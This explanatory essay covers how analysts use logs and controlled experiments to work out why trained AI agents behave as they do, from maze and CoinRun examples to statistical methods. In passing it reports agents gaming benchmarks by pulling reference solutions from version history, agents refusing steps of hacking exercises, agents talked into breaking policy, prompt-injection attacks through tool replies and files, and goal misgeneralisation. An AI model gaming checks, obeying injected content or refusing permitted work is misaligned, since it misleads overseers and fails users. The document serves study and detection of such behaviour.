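# Questions Analysts Ask About a Trained Agent's Behaviour, and Which of Them Need Controlled Experiments

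## What do analysts ask about a trained agent, and what would count as an answer?

A trained agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in a way it learned through training, rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Some agents are neural networks that learned to play games or steer robots by reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Others are language models with tools such as a web browser or a database. Analysts, the people who build, test and audit these systems, can watch what an agent does, but they usually have to investigate to find out why.

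An agent is trained in a small maze where a corridor forks at its far end. A reward pill lies at the left or right end of the fork, and a lamp shines on the side with the pill. The agent collects the pill in all of a thousand attempts, and the analyst wants to know why. The agent may be going to the pill, or it may be going to the light and would walk away from an unlit pill. Both kinds of agent would produce the same thousand records, so the analyst would have to put the lamp on the side without the pill to tell them apart.

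The maze and everything in it make up the agent's environment. A run is one episode from start to finish. A log records the observations, actions, tool calls and any reasoning the agent wrote during one or more runs. The analyst wants to identify the policy, which is the rule (usually probabilistic) the agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action.

### The questions, and where they come from

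Much the same questions come up whether the agent plays a game or answers customers' emails:

- What is the agent responding to?
- Will it act the same way in other settings, and when it does not think it is being tested?
- Does it remember and plan, and by what route does a cause reach its action?
- What would it have done in this run if one thing had been different?
- Which step in a long run caused the failure?
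- Did it mean to do that, or was it confused?
- Is the agent's own account of its reasons true?
- What in its training made it behave this way?

Several of these questions are older than today's language-model agents. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind technical report, works through six questions it presents as typical of an analyst, each in a toy grid world. Does reward guide the agent, or does something else? Does the agent use its own memory, or rely on its surroundings to store information? Does it solve every task of a given class? What would it have done in a different setting? What mechanism drives the behaviour, for instance which of two agents that move together is the leader? Through which intermediate steps does a fact about the world affect the decision? The question of which step caused a failure became pressing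 later, as agents began to work through long tasks with tools. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a developer who has the complete record of a failed run but does not know which step caused the failure, and so does not know what to fix.

Research on explanation is another source of questions. *Questioning the AI* (2020) describes how Lim and Dey collected questions from the public about devices that adapt to their surroundings, and sorted them into types such as input, output, why, why not, how, what else and what if. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) applies and extends a later question bank that includes "how to be that" (what would have to change for the system to give a different output) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the output). For reinforcement learning, *Why?* (2021) gives the why-question a standard form (why the agent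 would take a certain action in a certain state) and adds a "when" question about the region of states in which the agent takes that action.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, explain why an agent acted as it did by looking for a similar situation in which it would have acted differently. They tried four search methods on an agent that moves bicycles between the stations of a simulated bike-sharing system. Three of the methods step through the simulation, and for these the researchers had to add a way to reset it to intermediate states. The fourth learns from recorded data alone, and 18% of the situations it produced broke basic constraints, such as a station's capacity for bikes. The other three methods produced no such situations.

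People may want to know *why* less than this literature suggests. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) covers only "why" and "why not" questions, citing a 2009 finding that people demand those most. But in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017), Penney, Dodge and colleagues had 20 experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II assess a player they believed was an AI but who was actually a human professional. Over 70% of their questions concerned what was going on, and only 10% asked why the player did or did not do something. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues collected 1,893 questions about household robots from 100 people. Questions about details of what the robot had done made up 21.4%, and why-questions made up 9.8%. People rated why-questions second-lowest in importance,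 and rated questions about how the robot would cope with difficulties and make sure it acted correctly highest.

These were spectators and prospective owners, whose needs differ from those of someone debugging an agent. Still, the result counts against treating "why" as the only kind of question. A record of the robot's behaviour shows what it did, but asking what it would do if it dropped the laundry concerns a run that may never have happened.

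### What an answer has to contain

The question "Why did it go left?" is imprecise. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophical and psychological work on explanation, treats why-questions as contrastive, meaning that the asker wants to know why the agent went left *rather than right*, or rather than standing still. These questions can have different answers. The review also discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets and ball bearings are both round, but only ball bearings are round for a purpose. For the maze agent, "the light was on the left" answers "how come?", while "to get the pill" answers "what for?" and needs evidence of a goal as well as a trigger.

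Analysts also ask which part of the system produces a behaviour. An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists training data, training goal, network architecture, the surrounding software and the context of the conversation as sources of a language model's behaviour. Its best example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refused to criticise China's ruling party. When users downloaded the network and ran it without the surrounding software, the refusals disappeared, which showed that the software was their source.

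*A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) turns that move into a general rule. The analyst varies the agent's role, prompt, objective and constraints. A pattern that shifts probably comes from those conditions, and one that persists probably comes from the network itself. The paper proposes this rule without testing it in an experiment, and a pattern can also persist because the analyst varied the wrong thing. Still, it is the right kind of rule, because a useful answer to "why" commits the analyst to a prediction, which another person can check, about what would change the behaviour and what would not. The answer need not mention neurons. Déletang and colleagues, for example, accept "the agent prefers green over red apples".

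### The loop, and what a random seed does

To make such predictions exact, Déletang and colleagues write agent and environment as a loop of four equations. At time step t:

- the world changes: wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)
- the agent receives an observation: oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)
- its memory changes: mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)
- it acts: aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

The capital letters are functions, and M and A together make up the policy. The new state of the world depends on the old one and on the agent's last action. The agent has access only to the observation and its memory, not to the world state. The symbol ω (omega) is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator and so determines every chance event that follows. Each line would be a probability distribution without the seed, but including it means that the same seed and starting point reproduce the run exactly. If the analyst changes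 one thing and keeps the seed, any later difference comes from that change.

Language-model agents fit the same scheme but have more parts. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent's state leads to a generated text, the text to an action such as a tool call, and the action to an observation and an updated state. The text is sampled from a distribution unless the analyst fixes the random-number state, model weights, context, sampling procedure and numerical environment, which makes it a deterministic function of its inputs. However, fixing the seed does not prevent a web page or a database row from changing.

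A shared server can also give a different reply to the same prompt when it is busy, even if the model always picks its most probable next word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to batching. The server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order gives slightly different sums. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed does replay exactly.

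### Three kinds of query

Suppose that the builder of the maze tosses a coin before each run and puts both pill and lamp on the side it picks. Write C for the coin, R for the pill's side, L for the lamp's side and T for the end the agent goes to. Then

- C = left or right, with equal chance
- R = C
- L = C
- T = f(R, L, U), where U is any randomness in the agent itself.

This is a structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and random variation. The equation for T is T = R in a pill-seeking agent and T = L in a light-seeking agent. An analyst can use the model to answer three kinds of query, and the answers differ between the two agents.

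| Kind of query | Question | Pill-seeker | Light-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | In runs with the pill on the left, how often does the agent go left? | always | always |
| Intervention | If the analyst puts the pill on the left, how often does it go left? | always | half the time |
| Counterfactual | In a run where pill and agent were both on the left, would it still have gone left had the pill been on the right? | no | yes |

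Association is the conditional probability P(T = left | R = left), which an analyst can compute by counting runs in the log. Intervention is written P(T = left | do(R = left)), using the do-operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The do-operator replaces the equation R = C with R = left and leaves the other equations unchanged. The coin still determines where the lamp goes, so the lamp is on the left in only half the runs, and the light-seeker follows the lamp.

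The counterfactual concerns one particular run and takes three steps. First, the analyst infers the result of the coin toss from what happened. The pill was on the left, so the coin came up left and the lamp was on the left too. Second, the analyst sets R = right. Third, the analyst recomputes T, keeping the coin as it was. The light-seeker goes left for certain, rather than half the time, because the lamp was on the left in this run.

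The coin is a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause (the pill's position) and the behaviour (through the lamp), so the two vary together even when neither affects the other. For the light-seeker, the lamp is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the behaviour. The coin influences this agent only through the lamp. Mediators matter a great deal in long runs, where later steps respond to earlier ones. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, purely because it changed what the agent chose to do at a later step.

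Pearl arranged the three kinds of query in a hierarchy, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Data from a lower level are generally not enough to answer a question at a higher one. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. The data are sometimes enough when combined with further assumptions about the structure.

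Experiments can fall short in the same way. Suppose one agent goes left or right at random, regardless of where the pill is, and another chooses at random whether to go towards the pill or away from it. Wherever the analyst puts the pill, both agents end up on the left half the time, so the experiment can't tell them apart. But if the pill had been on the other side in a particular run, and the random choice had come out the same, the first agent would have gone to the same end and the second to the opposite one. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl's own summary, notes that nobody can go back to patients who took a drug and see how they would have fared without it. With an agent in a simulator, the analyst can make this kind of comparison by restoring the start of the run, keeping the seed and moving the pill.

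### A simulator and a way of working

Déletang and colleagues' method uses a simulator that couples an agent to an environment and, for a given seed, generates a trace of internal states, observations and actions. The simulator can rewind the trace to any step or extend it. Analysts can start a fresh run with a new seed, or change the state at the second step to create a branch that shares its first step with the original.

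The analyst first places the trained agent in test environments and interferes with it to learn which questions are worth asking, then builds a causal model with a handful of variables. Some variables describe the run ("agent takes left path") and others are hypotheses ("the agent avoids lava tiles"). If the model needs a probability that the analyst does not know, the analyst estimates it from repeated runs, typically 1,000. Each estimate starts from a flat prior, which treats all outcomes as equally likely before there are any data. With two possible outcomes, one that occurs in all of 250 runs therefore gets a probability of 251/252, or about 0.996, rather than 1. If an intervention forces something that the system would never do by itself, such as making a lava tile appear beside the agent, the analyst needs new runs from that point on, because the ordinary runs contain no data about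 it. Software then computes the answers to the analyst's queries, and the analyst checks them in the simulator.

All of this treats the agent as a black box. The analyst does not know how it was trained, but can compare it with a collection of other trained agents. The most demanding part is finding the right hypotheses and experiments. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that this takes human ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they do not know how to automate it. In a grid world, an analyst can often spot the confounder by looking. Déletang and colleagues report the number of runs but no confidence intervals, so small differences between their probabilities deserve little weight.

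They expected the approach to carry over to language models. Shah has since represented a language-model agent's run as a structural causal model with five do-operations: redraw an action from the same policy, force an action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from some step onward. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools because real actions, such as issuing a refund, can't be undone.

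Déletang and colleagues claim that none of the questions in their six cases can be answered by observation alone, and that each requires experiments with deliberately chosen manipulations. In a footnote, they allow that observation can sometimes reveal part of a causal structure.

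## Which questions can be answered from logs alone?

Déletang and colleagues chose six questions about causes. Many of the questions people ask about an agent are simpler and concern only what it did. An analyst with a complete log can answer those by reading it, by hand or with software. The analyst can also settle some causal questions from logs, but only under conditions that they have to state and defend.

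### What happened, how often and in what order

An analyst can use logs to establish what an agent did, how often and in what order, whether it broke a rule in its instructions, and how its habits differ from another agent's. The main obstacle is volume. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, which produced 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of logs. No team can read that much, so analysts first go through the logs with software.

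Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* runs "scanners" over logs. A scanner either matches text patterns or uses a language model to judge whether some behaviour is present, and the analyst can check its results against human labels. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, helps an analyst turn a vague category such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a language model can apply. *Transect* (2026), which builds on Scout, puts activity labels, recorded events and token use on one timeline, so a reviewer can see how they line up within a run. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US government centre CAISI, describes a method in which three language models score each log against a rubric. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5.

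Simple pattern matching is often not enough to find a behaviour in logs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, looked into unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking exercises and found that the agent had sometimes declined key steps as too dangerous. Their scanner searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few of these refusals, but it missed others because models refuse in many ways. They recommend breaking a broad question such as "why did the agent fail?" into signals that a scanner can count, such as refusals or "command not found" errors.

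Counting also requires labels that different people apply in the same way. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents Act·ONOMY, a taxonomy built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. It has 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and reflecting), 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories, which are the most specific labels. Two of the researchers independently labelled 20 new sentences. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for subactions. A language model's agreement with the main human coder was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for subactions. Sentences from published papers are probably easier to label than raw logs.

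Gao and colleagues then had software label 100 runs from each of three agents. "Executing" made up 29.5% of the labels for SWE-Agent and 17.3% for HyperAgent, while "reasoning" made up 15.7% and 24.0%, respectively. Both agents repair software, but the runs covered different problems. The third agent, AG2, had the largest share of "evaluating" labels, at 13.6%. It was solving maths problems, and its logs contained instructions to verify the answers. We can tell from the logs that the three agents behaved differently in these runs, but not whether the difference comes from the agents or from their tasks and instructions.

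Even a simple count covers only the runs in the sample. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. An analyst can use that sample to estimate how often the benchmarks wrongly failed a run, but not how often they wrongly passed one.

### Shortcuts that scores had hidden

Most benchmarks check only the agent's final output. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 passing runs to find out how the agents had passed. Software first flagged suspicious events, such as a search through a project's version history. A language model then read the run and labelled the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation, and a second model challenged the label. To label a pass a violation, the models needed evidence of a specific bypass, evidence that the agent had knowingly chosen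 it, and a link between the bypass and the grade.

Many of the violations came from agents finding the reference solution in the version history. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% of the 49 tasks compared, and Anthropic's later model Fable 5 on 73%. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The pass rates did not reveal the violations or how their frequency changed between models.

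The exact percentages depend on how strict the judge is. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the agent had earned its pass in 34, but one was consistently harsher, and kappa was only 0.25. But differences in strictness are unlikely to explain a swing from 73% to 11% under the same procedure.

The logs alone don't establish why the rates changed. Luo and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive because they did not give every model the same access to version history and the network. They also examined only passing runs, so if a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that run is not counted. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 tasks, and Fable 5's violation rate on those tasks was 67%, so selection accounts for about 7 points of the fall.

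Scores can also understate an agent's competence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which agents act as airline customer service representatives. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. After they removed those tasks, the average score for succeeding on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs also showed that simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often as they did Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar scores.

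### Causal answers without a new experiment

The UK's AI Security Institute holds that transcripts can help show why an agent fails, as well as how often. This is right when the log contains the obstacle itself, such as a bug or a refusal. But saying that the agent would have succeeded without the obstacle is a further claim about runs that never took place.

Analysts can easily mistake a correlation in logs for a causal effect. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent on 1,634 runs and found that agents that took steps to verify their results, for instance by writing tests, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. They describe verification as increasing the likelihood of success, and it may do so. But an agent that is stuck has no result to verify, and an easy task leaves more time for verifying, so the same figures could appear even if verification had no effect.

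Gao and colleagues report a similar pattern, in which an agent recognises that it cannot test its repair but submits it anyway. They found this in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. These counts are small, and repairs that are hard to test may also be hard to get right.

Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts not to make causal claims from logs without an experimental design or something close to one. Logs can meet that standard in three situations.

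The simplest case in which logs are enough is when chance assigned the cause. If the builder of the maze had tossed one coin for the pill and another for the lamp, the two would be independent, and P(T = left | R = left) would equal P(T = left | do(R = left)). The log would contain a randomised experiment, whether or not anyone had planned one. The same is true when a company gives each user one of two system prompts at random and records which. Analysts can then estimate the effect of the prompt from the log, but they still can't tell whether verification helps, because the agent decides when to verify.

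If chance did not assign the cause, the analyst may still be able to adjust for the confounders. Suppose that the builder uses a single coin, but the lamp ends up on the wrong side in one run out of ten. A thousand runs might look like this:

| Pill | Lamp | Runs | Agent went left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 450 | 450 |
| left | right | 50 | 10 |
| right | left | 50 | 40 |
| right | right | 450 | 0 |

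With the pill on the left, the agent went left in 460 of 500 runs, or 92%. With the pill on the right, it went left in 40 of 500, or 8%. It seems to care a great deal about the pill. To find the effect of placing the pill, the analyst uses the adjustment formula, here with L for the lamp's side:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σₗ P(T = left | R = left, L = l) × P(L = l)

The analyst works out how often the agent goes left for each position of the lamp, then averages the results, weighting each by how common that lamp position is overall. This gives 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 60% with the pill on the left, and 40% with it on the right. Moving the pill therefore changes how often the agent goes left by 20 percentage points, rather than 84. Moving the lamp changes it by 80 points, from 10% to 90%, so this agent mostly follows the light.

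Déletang and colleagues show that the ordinary conditional probability is also a weighted average of this kind. Its weights are P(L = l | R = left), which are 0.9 and 0.1 here because the lamp is usually on the pill's side. The adjustment formula replaces them with the probabilities the lamp's positions would have if someone placed the pill without regard to the lamp.

The formula gives the right answer only if the analyst has recorded every confounder or something that blocks its influence. The coin is not in the table, but it affects the agent only through the pill and the lamp, so recording the lamp is enough. The analyst must also avoid adjusting for anything that the cause changes. For example, an analyst measuring how much vague instructions lower an agent's success rate should not compare only runs with equal numbers of tool errors. Vague instructions may lower the success rate by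 causing tool errors, and the comparison would hide that effect.

The other requirement is coverage: the log must contain every combination of conditions that the formula uses. In the original maze, the pill and lamp were always on the same side, so the two middle rows of the table would be empty and the formula could not be calculated. Having only a few runs of a combination is a milder form of the same problem. The 60% above depends on the 50 runs with the pill on the left and the lamp on the right, which are few enough that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 67%.

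Coverage is hard to achieve with language-model agents. A log can in principle hold everything the model read before it acted, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this input can be difficult to reconstruct in full, because the benchmark, the surrounding software and the model's provider each supply part of it. Long inputs also almost never repeat exactly, so the analyst has to group runs by broad features such as the task, and any feature left out of the grouping could be a confounder.

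### Scoring a policy that never ran

The third situation makes use of the agent's own randomness. If the log includes the probability with which the agent chose each action, an analyst can estimate how well a different policy would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation. Each run receives a weight equal to the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one:

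estimated success = (1/n) × Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of runs, xᵢ is what the agent had observed in run i, aᵢ is what it did, μ is the old policy, π is the new one, and rᵢ is 1 if the run ended well and 0 if not.

A hypothetical customer-service agent either handles a request alone or hands it over to a person. It hands over easy requests with probability 0.1 and hard ones with probability 0.5. The company wants to know what would happen if the agent handed over every request.

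| Request | Agent's choice | Recorded probability | Runs | Ended well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | pass on | 0.1 | 50 | 45 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| easy | handle alone | 0.9 | 450 | 405 | 0 |
| hard | pass on | 0.5 | 250 | 200 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| hard | handle alone | 0.5 | 250 | 100 | 0 |

Of the 300 requests that the agent passed on, 245 (82%) ended well. That figure is too low as a forecast, because most of the 300 were hard. Reweighting gives (45 × 10 + 200 × 2) / 1,000 = 85%. The calculation does not use the column that labels requests as easy or hard. The analyst does not need to know what about each request affected the agent's choice, because the recorded probabilities already reflect it.

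More than half of that estimate comes from 45 runs, each of which counts ten times. If one of them had ended badly, the estimate would have dropped by one percentage point. If the old agent had never passed on an easy request, there would be no runs to reweight, so coverage matters here too. The same problem arises in every situation if an agent always picks its most probable action.

The problem is worse for long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, the run gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and a few such runs can outweigh all the others. The method therefore works better for single decisions and small policy changes than for long tasks with tools.

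### Why more logs do not help

In the original maze, a million more runs would be no more useful than the first thousand. The causal hierarchy theorem (Bareinboim and colleagues, 2022) generalises this point. Suppose an analyst has an endless log of some system and can compute every observational probability exactly. For almost every causal model that could have produced the log, another model would produce exactly the same probabilities but a different result for at least one intervention. The pill-seeking and light-seeking agents are such a pair.

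"Almost every" here means that exceptions exist, but a model whose parameters are drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one.

The theorem applies to data when nothing is known about how they arose. It does not conflict with the calculations above, because each relies on knowing something about the data's origin: that a coin decided which prompt a user got, that nothing but the lamp linked the pill's position to the agent's choice, or that the agent really used the recorded probabilities. An analyst has to learn these things from the people or the code that produced the log. Knowing the order of events can also rule out an explanation of a correlation. The pill was in place before the agent reached the fork, so the agent's choice cannot have moved it, but a confounder remains possible.

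### A question that 24,000 runs could not settle

For example, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, asked how successful attacks reach an agent. An attack is planted content that tries to get the agent to do something unsafe. It can arrive in the reply of a service the agent calls, or in local material such as a file or the agent's stored memory. They used ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded runs in which agents work on 300 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is harmless, and the other contains an attack.

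The route could be identified for 266 of the 300 pairs. Of the 9,199 successful attacks in those tasks, 84.9% came through service replies. That share mostly reflects how the makers of the benchmark divided up the tasks, rather than a particular weakness to service replies, because 225 of the 266 pairs, or 84.6%, were built to use them. Attacks succeeded in 57.9% of the runs that used service replies and in 56.5% of those that used local material.

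Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the type of unsafe behaviour and the method of attack. They report an odds ratio, which compares the number of successful attacks per unsuccessful one between the two routes, so 1 means no difference. Their estimate was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with service replies being considerably safer than local material or considerably more dangerous.

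The log's limited coverage is a large part of the trouble. Only one attack method appeared with both routes, in 195 pairs that used service replies and just 12 that used local material. For every other method, the log has no runs that allow a comparison between the two routes.

The measurements also depended on the attack's route. To check whether an agent had encountered the attack, Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked for the planted content in the log. They found it in 96.7% of runs where the attack came through service replies, but only 69.3% of runs where it came through local material. Among the runs where they found it, attacks through local material succeeded more often (65.8% versus 58.5%), which reverses the direction of the headline figure.

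Agents failed 13.5% of the harmless task versions in the service group and 8.8% of those in the local group. These versions contained no attack, so the two groups of tasks evidently differed in other ways.

Before computing any results, Pakhomov and Nijkamp required the data to include at least three kinds of route, with enough tasks in each, and a detection rate of at least 70% for each kind. The data met neither requirement, so they declared the question unanswerable from this log. To answer it with an experiment, researchers could plant the same attack in the same task, once in a service reply and once in a file, and run the agent many times on each version.

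### Four classes of question

These cases suggest sorting analysts' questions by the evidence they require.

| Class | What the analyst needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read off the log | Complete records and a clear definition of the behaviour | How often did the agent submit code without testing it? |
| Inferred from logs under stated conditions | A randomly assigned cause, or recorded confounders with full coverage, or recorded action probabilities | How many requests would end well if the agent passed them all on? |
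| Needs an experiment | The ability to change one thing and run the agent again | Does the agent follow the pill or the lamp, if the two have always coincided? |
| Needs an experiment and further assumptions | New runs, plus a premise that no run can confirm by itself | Did the agent mean to mislead the user? |

Whether a question can be answered from logs alone depends on the log as well as on the wording of the question. The question about the pill and the lamp needs an experiment in the original maze, but an analyst can answer it from the log if the lamp is sometimes on the wrong side. If developers randomise a few conditions during ordinary use and record the probabilities of the agent's actions, they can later answer some causal questions without running the agent again.

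## What is the agent responding to?

Déletang and colleagues tested trained agents in a T-shaped maze much like the one with the lamp, except that the misleading cue is the floor, which is either sand or grass. In ordinary runs, sand means the pill is on the left and grass means it is on the right. Agent A trained only in these two versions, while agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position. Both find the pill in over 98% of ordinary runs.

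### Moving the pill but not the floor

The experimenters picked one of the two ordinary mazes at random, then chose at random whether to move the pill to the other end, leaving the floor as it was. They also did the reverse, setting the floor at random and leaving the pill in place. The first four rows of the table are their estimates from 1,000 runs, and the last two are differences calculated from their figures.

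| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs, pill on the left: goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Ordinary runs, pill on the right: goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the left: goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Analyst puts the pill on the right: goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Change in the probability of going left when the pill moves | 0.009 | 0.992 |
| Change in the probability of going left when the floor changes | 0.983 | 0.012 |

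Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill. A's results of 0.536 and 0.473 may look like a slight preference for the left, but they add up to about 1, as they should for an agent that ignores the pill. Such an agent finds the pill only when the floor happens to match, so the gap between the two figures probably means that one floor came up a little more often than the other. (The technical report's text pairs sand with the left, but its results have agent A going left on grass. One pair of labels must be the wrong way round, which does not affect the size of the effect.)

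Ordinary logs of this maze lack the coverage that the adjustment formula needs. Each floor appears in half the runs, so the formula becomes:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = ½ × P(T = left | sand, R = left) + ½ × P(T = left | grass, R = left)

The first probability, estimated from the log, is about 0.996. The second can't be estimated from the log, because no ordinary run has a grass floor with the pill on the left. No ordinary run has a sand floor with the pill on the right either. The second probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer could be anywhere between 0.498 and 0.998. Agents A and B are near opposite ends of that range. The experimenters created the missing combinations by moving the pill in a random half of the runs.

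### Which of two agents is leading?

The agent's choice cannot affect the floor in this maze. In other environments, a cue and an action may be correlated because the action causes the cue. Déletang and colleagues study the direction of influence with two agents, blue and red, that step left or right along a corridor. One leads, choosing its direction at random, and the other copies the leader but deviates 10% of the time. The analyst wants to know which one leads, but cannot tell from the order of events because both agents move at the same time.

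Suppose both go left. The probability of this is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if blue leads, and also 0.45 if red leads. Each combination of moves has the same probability under both explanations, so an analyst who starts at 50% for each explanation will stay there, however many runs the log contains.

Now the analyst forces red to go left. If blue leads, it takes no notice of red and goes left with probability 0.5. If red leads, blue copies it and goes left with probability 0.9. Red's own move no longer counts as evidence for either explanation, because the analyst chose it. By Bayes' rule:

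- if blue goes left, P(blue leads) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 0.36
- if blue goes right, P(blue leads) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.30 ≈ 0.83

Déletang and colleagues got 0.361 and 0.823, using probabilities that they had estimated from 1,000 simulated runs.

One push is fairly weak evidence, but many pushes together can be strong evidence. Each time blue goes the same way as red, we multiply the odds that blue leads by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each time it goes the other way, we multiply them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. If red leads, ten pushes will typically produce nine matches and one mismatch, which lowers the probability that blue leads to about 2.5%. If blue leads, five of each is typical, and the probability rises to over 99%.

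### The brake light

The same confusion of cause and effect can arise when an agent learns from demonstrations. In imitation learning, developers train a network to predict what an expert would do in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake while the light is off. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

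They tested this idea by adding the expert's previous action to what the network could see, for example as a small number in the corner of an Atari game's screen. Networks given this information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks without it, or never did. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the networks with the extra information were better at predicting the expert's moves in demonstrations held back from training, but worse at playing.

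De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues. Networks that saw the car's recent path were better at predicting demonstrations held back from training than networks that did not, but they averaged 6.49 collisions rather than 3.38, with wide variation. Testing on more recorded data does not reveal the fault, because the light and the braking occur together in that data too.

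*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. It attributes these driving failures to feedback-driven covariate shift, in which the network's own actions lead it into situations that are distributed differently from those in the demonstrations. It proposes measuring and correcting for that shift rather than searching for the true causes of the expert's actions. The dispute matters a good deal for repairing the agent but less for diagnosing it, because under either account an analyst can test whether the network relies on the light by switching the light on and off.

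The problem persists in current robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standing hazard and notes that each instance has so far needed its own fix. In the paper, a small module learns to correct a large robot model from the moments when a human operator takes over. The module's target is the operator's action minus the model's action. If the module receives the model's action as input, it can learn to cancel that action, and then has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. The paper therefore leaves the model's action out of the module's input. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%. That comparison is with the uncorrected robot, so it does not isolate the effect of leaving out the action.

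### The coin at the end of the level

Agents that learn from reward rather than by copying an expert can also pick up the wrong cue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

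In goal misgeneralisation, an agent earns little reward in a new environment but still acts as though it were pursuing a goal. One way to define this precisely is to compare how probable a run would be under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward with how probable it would be under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

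An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's rate is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

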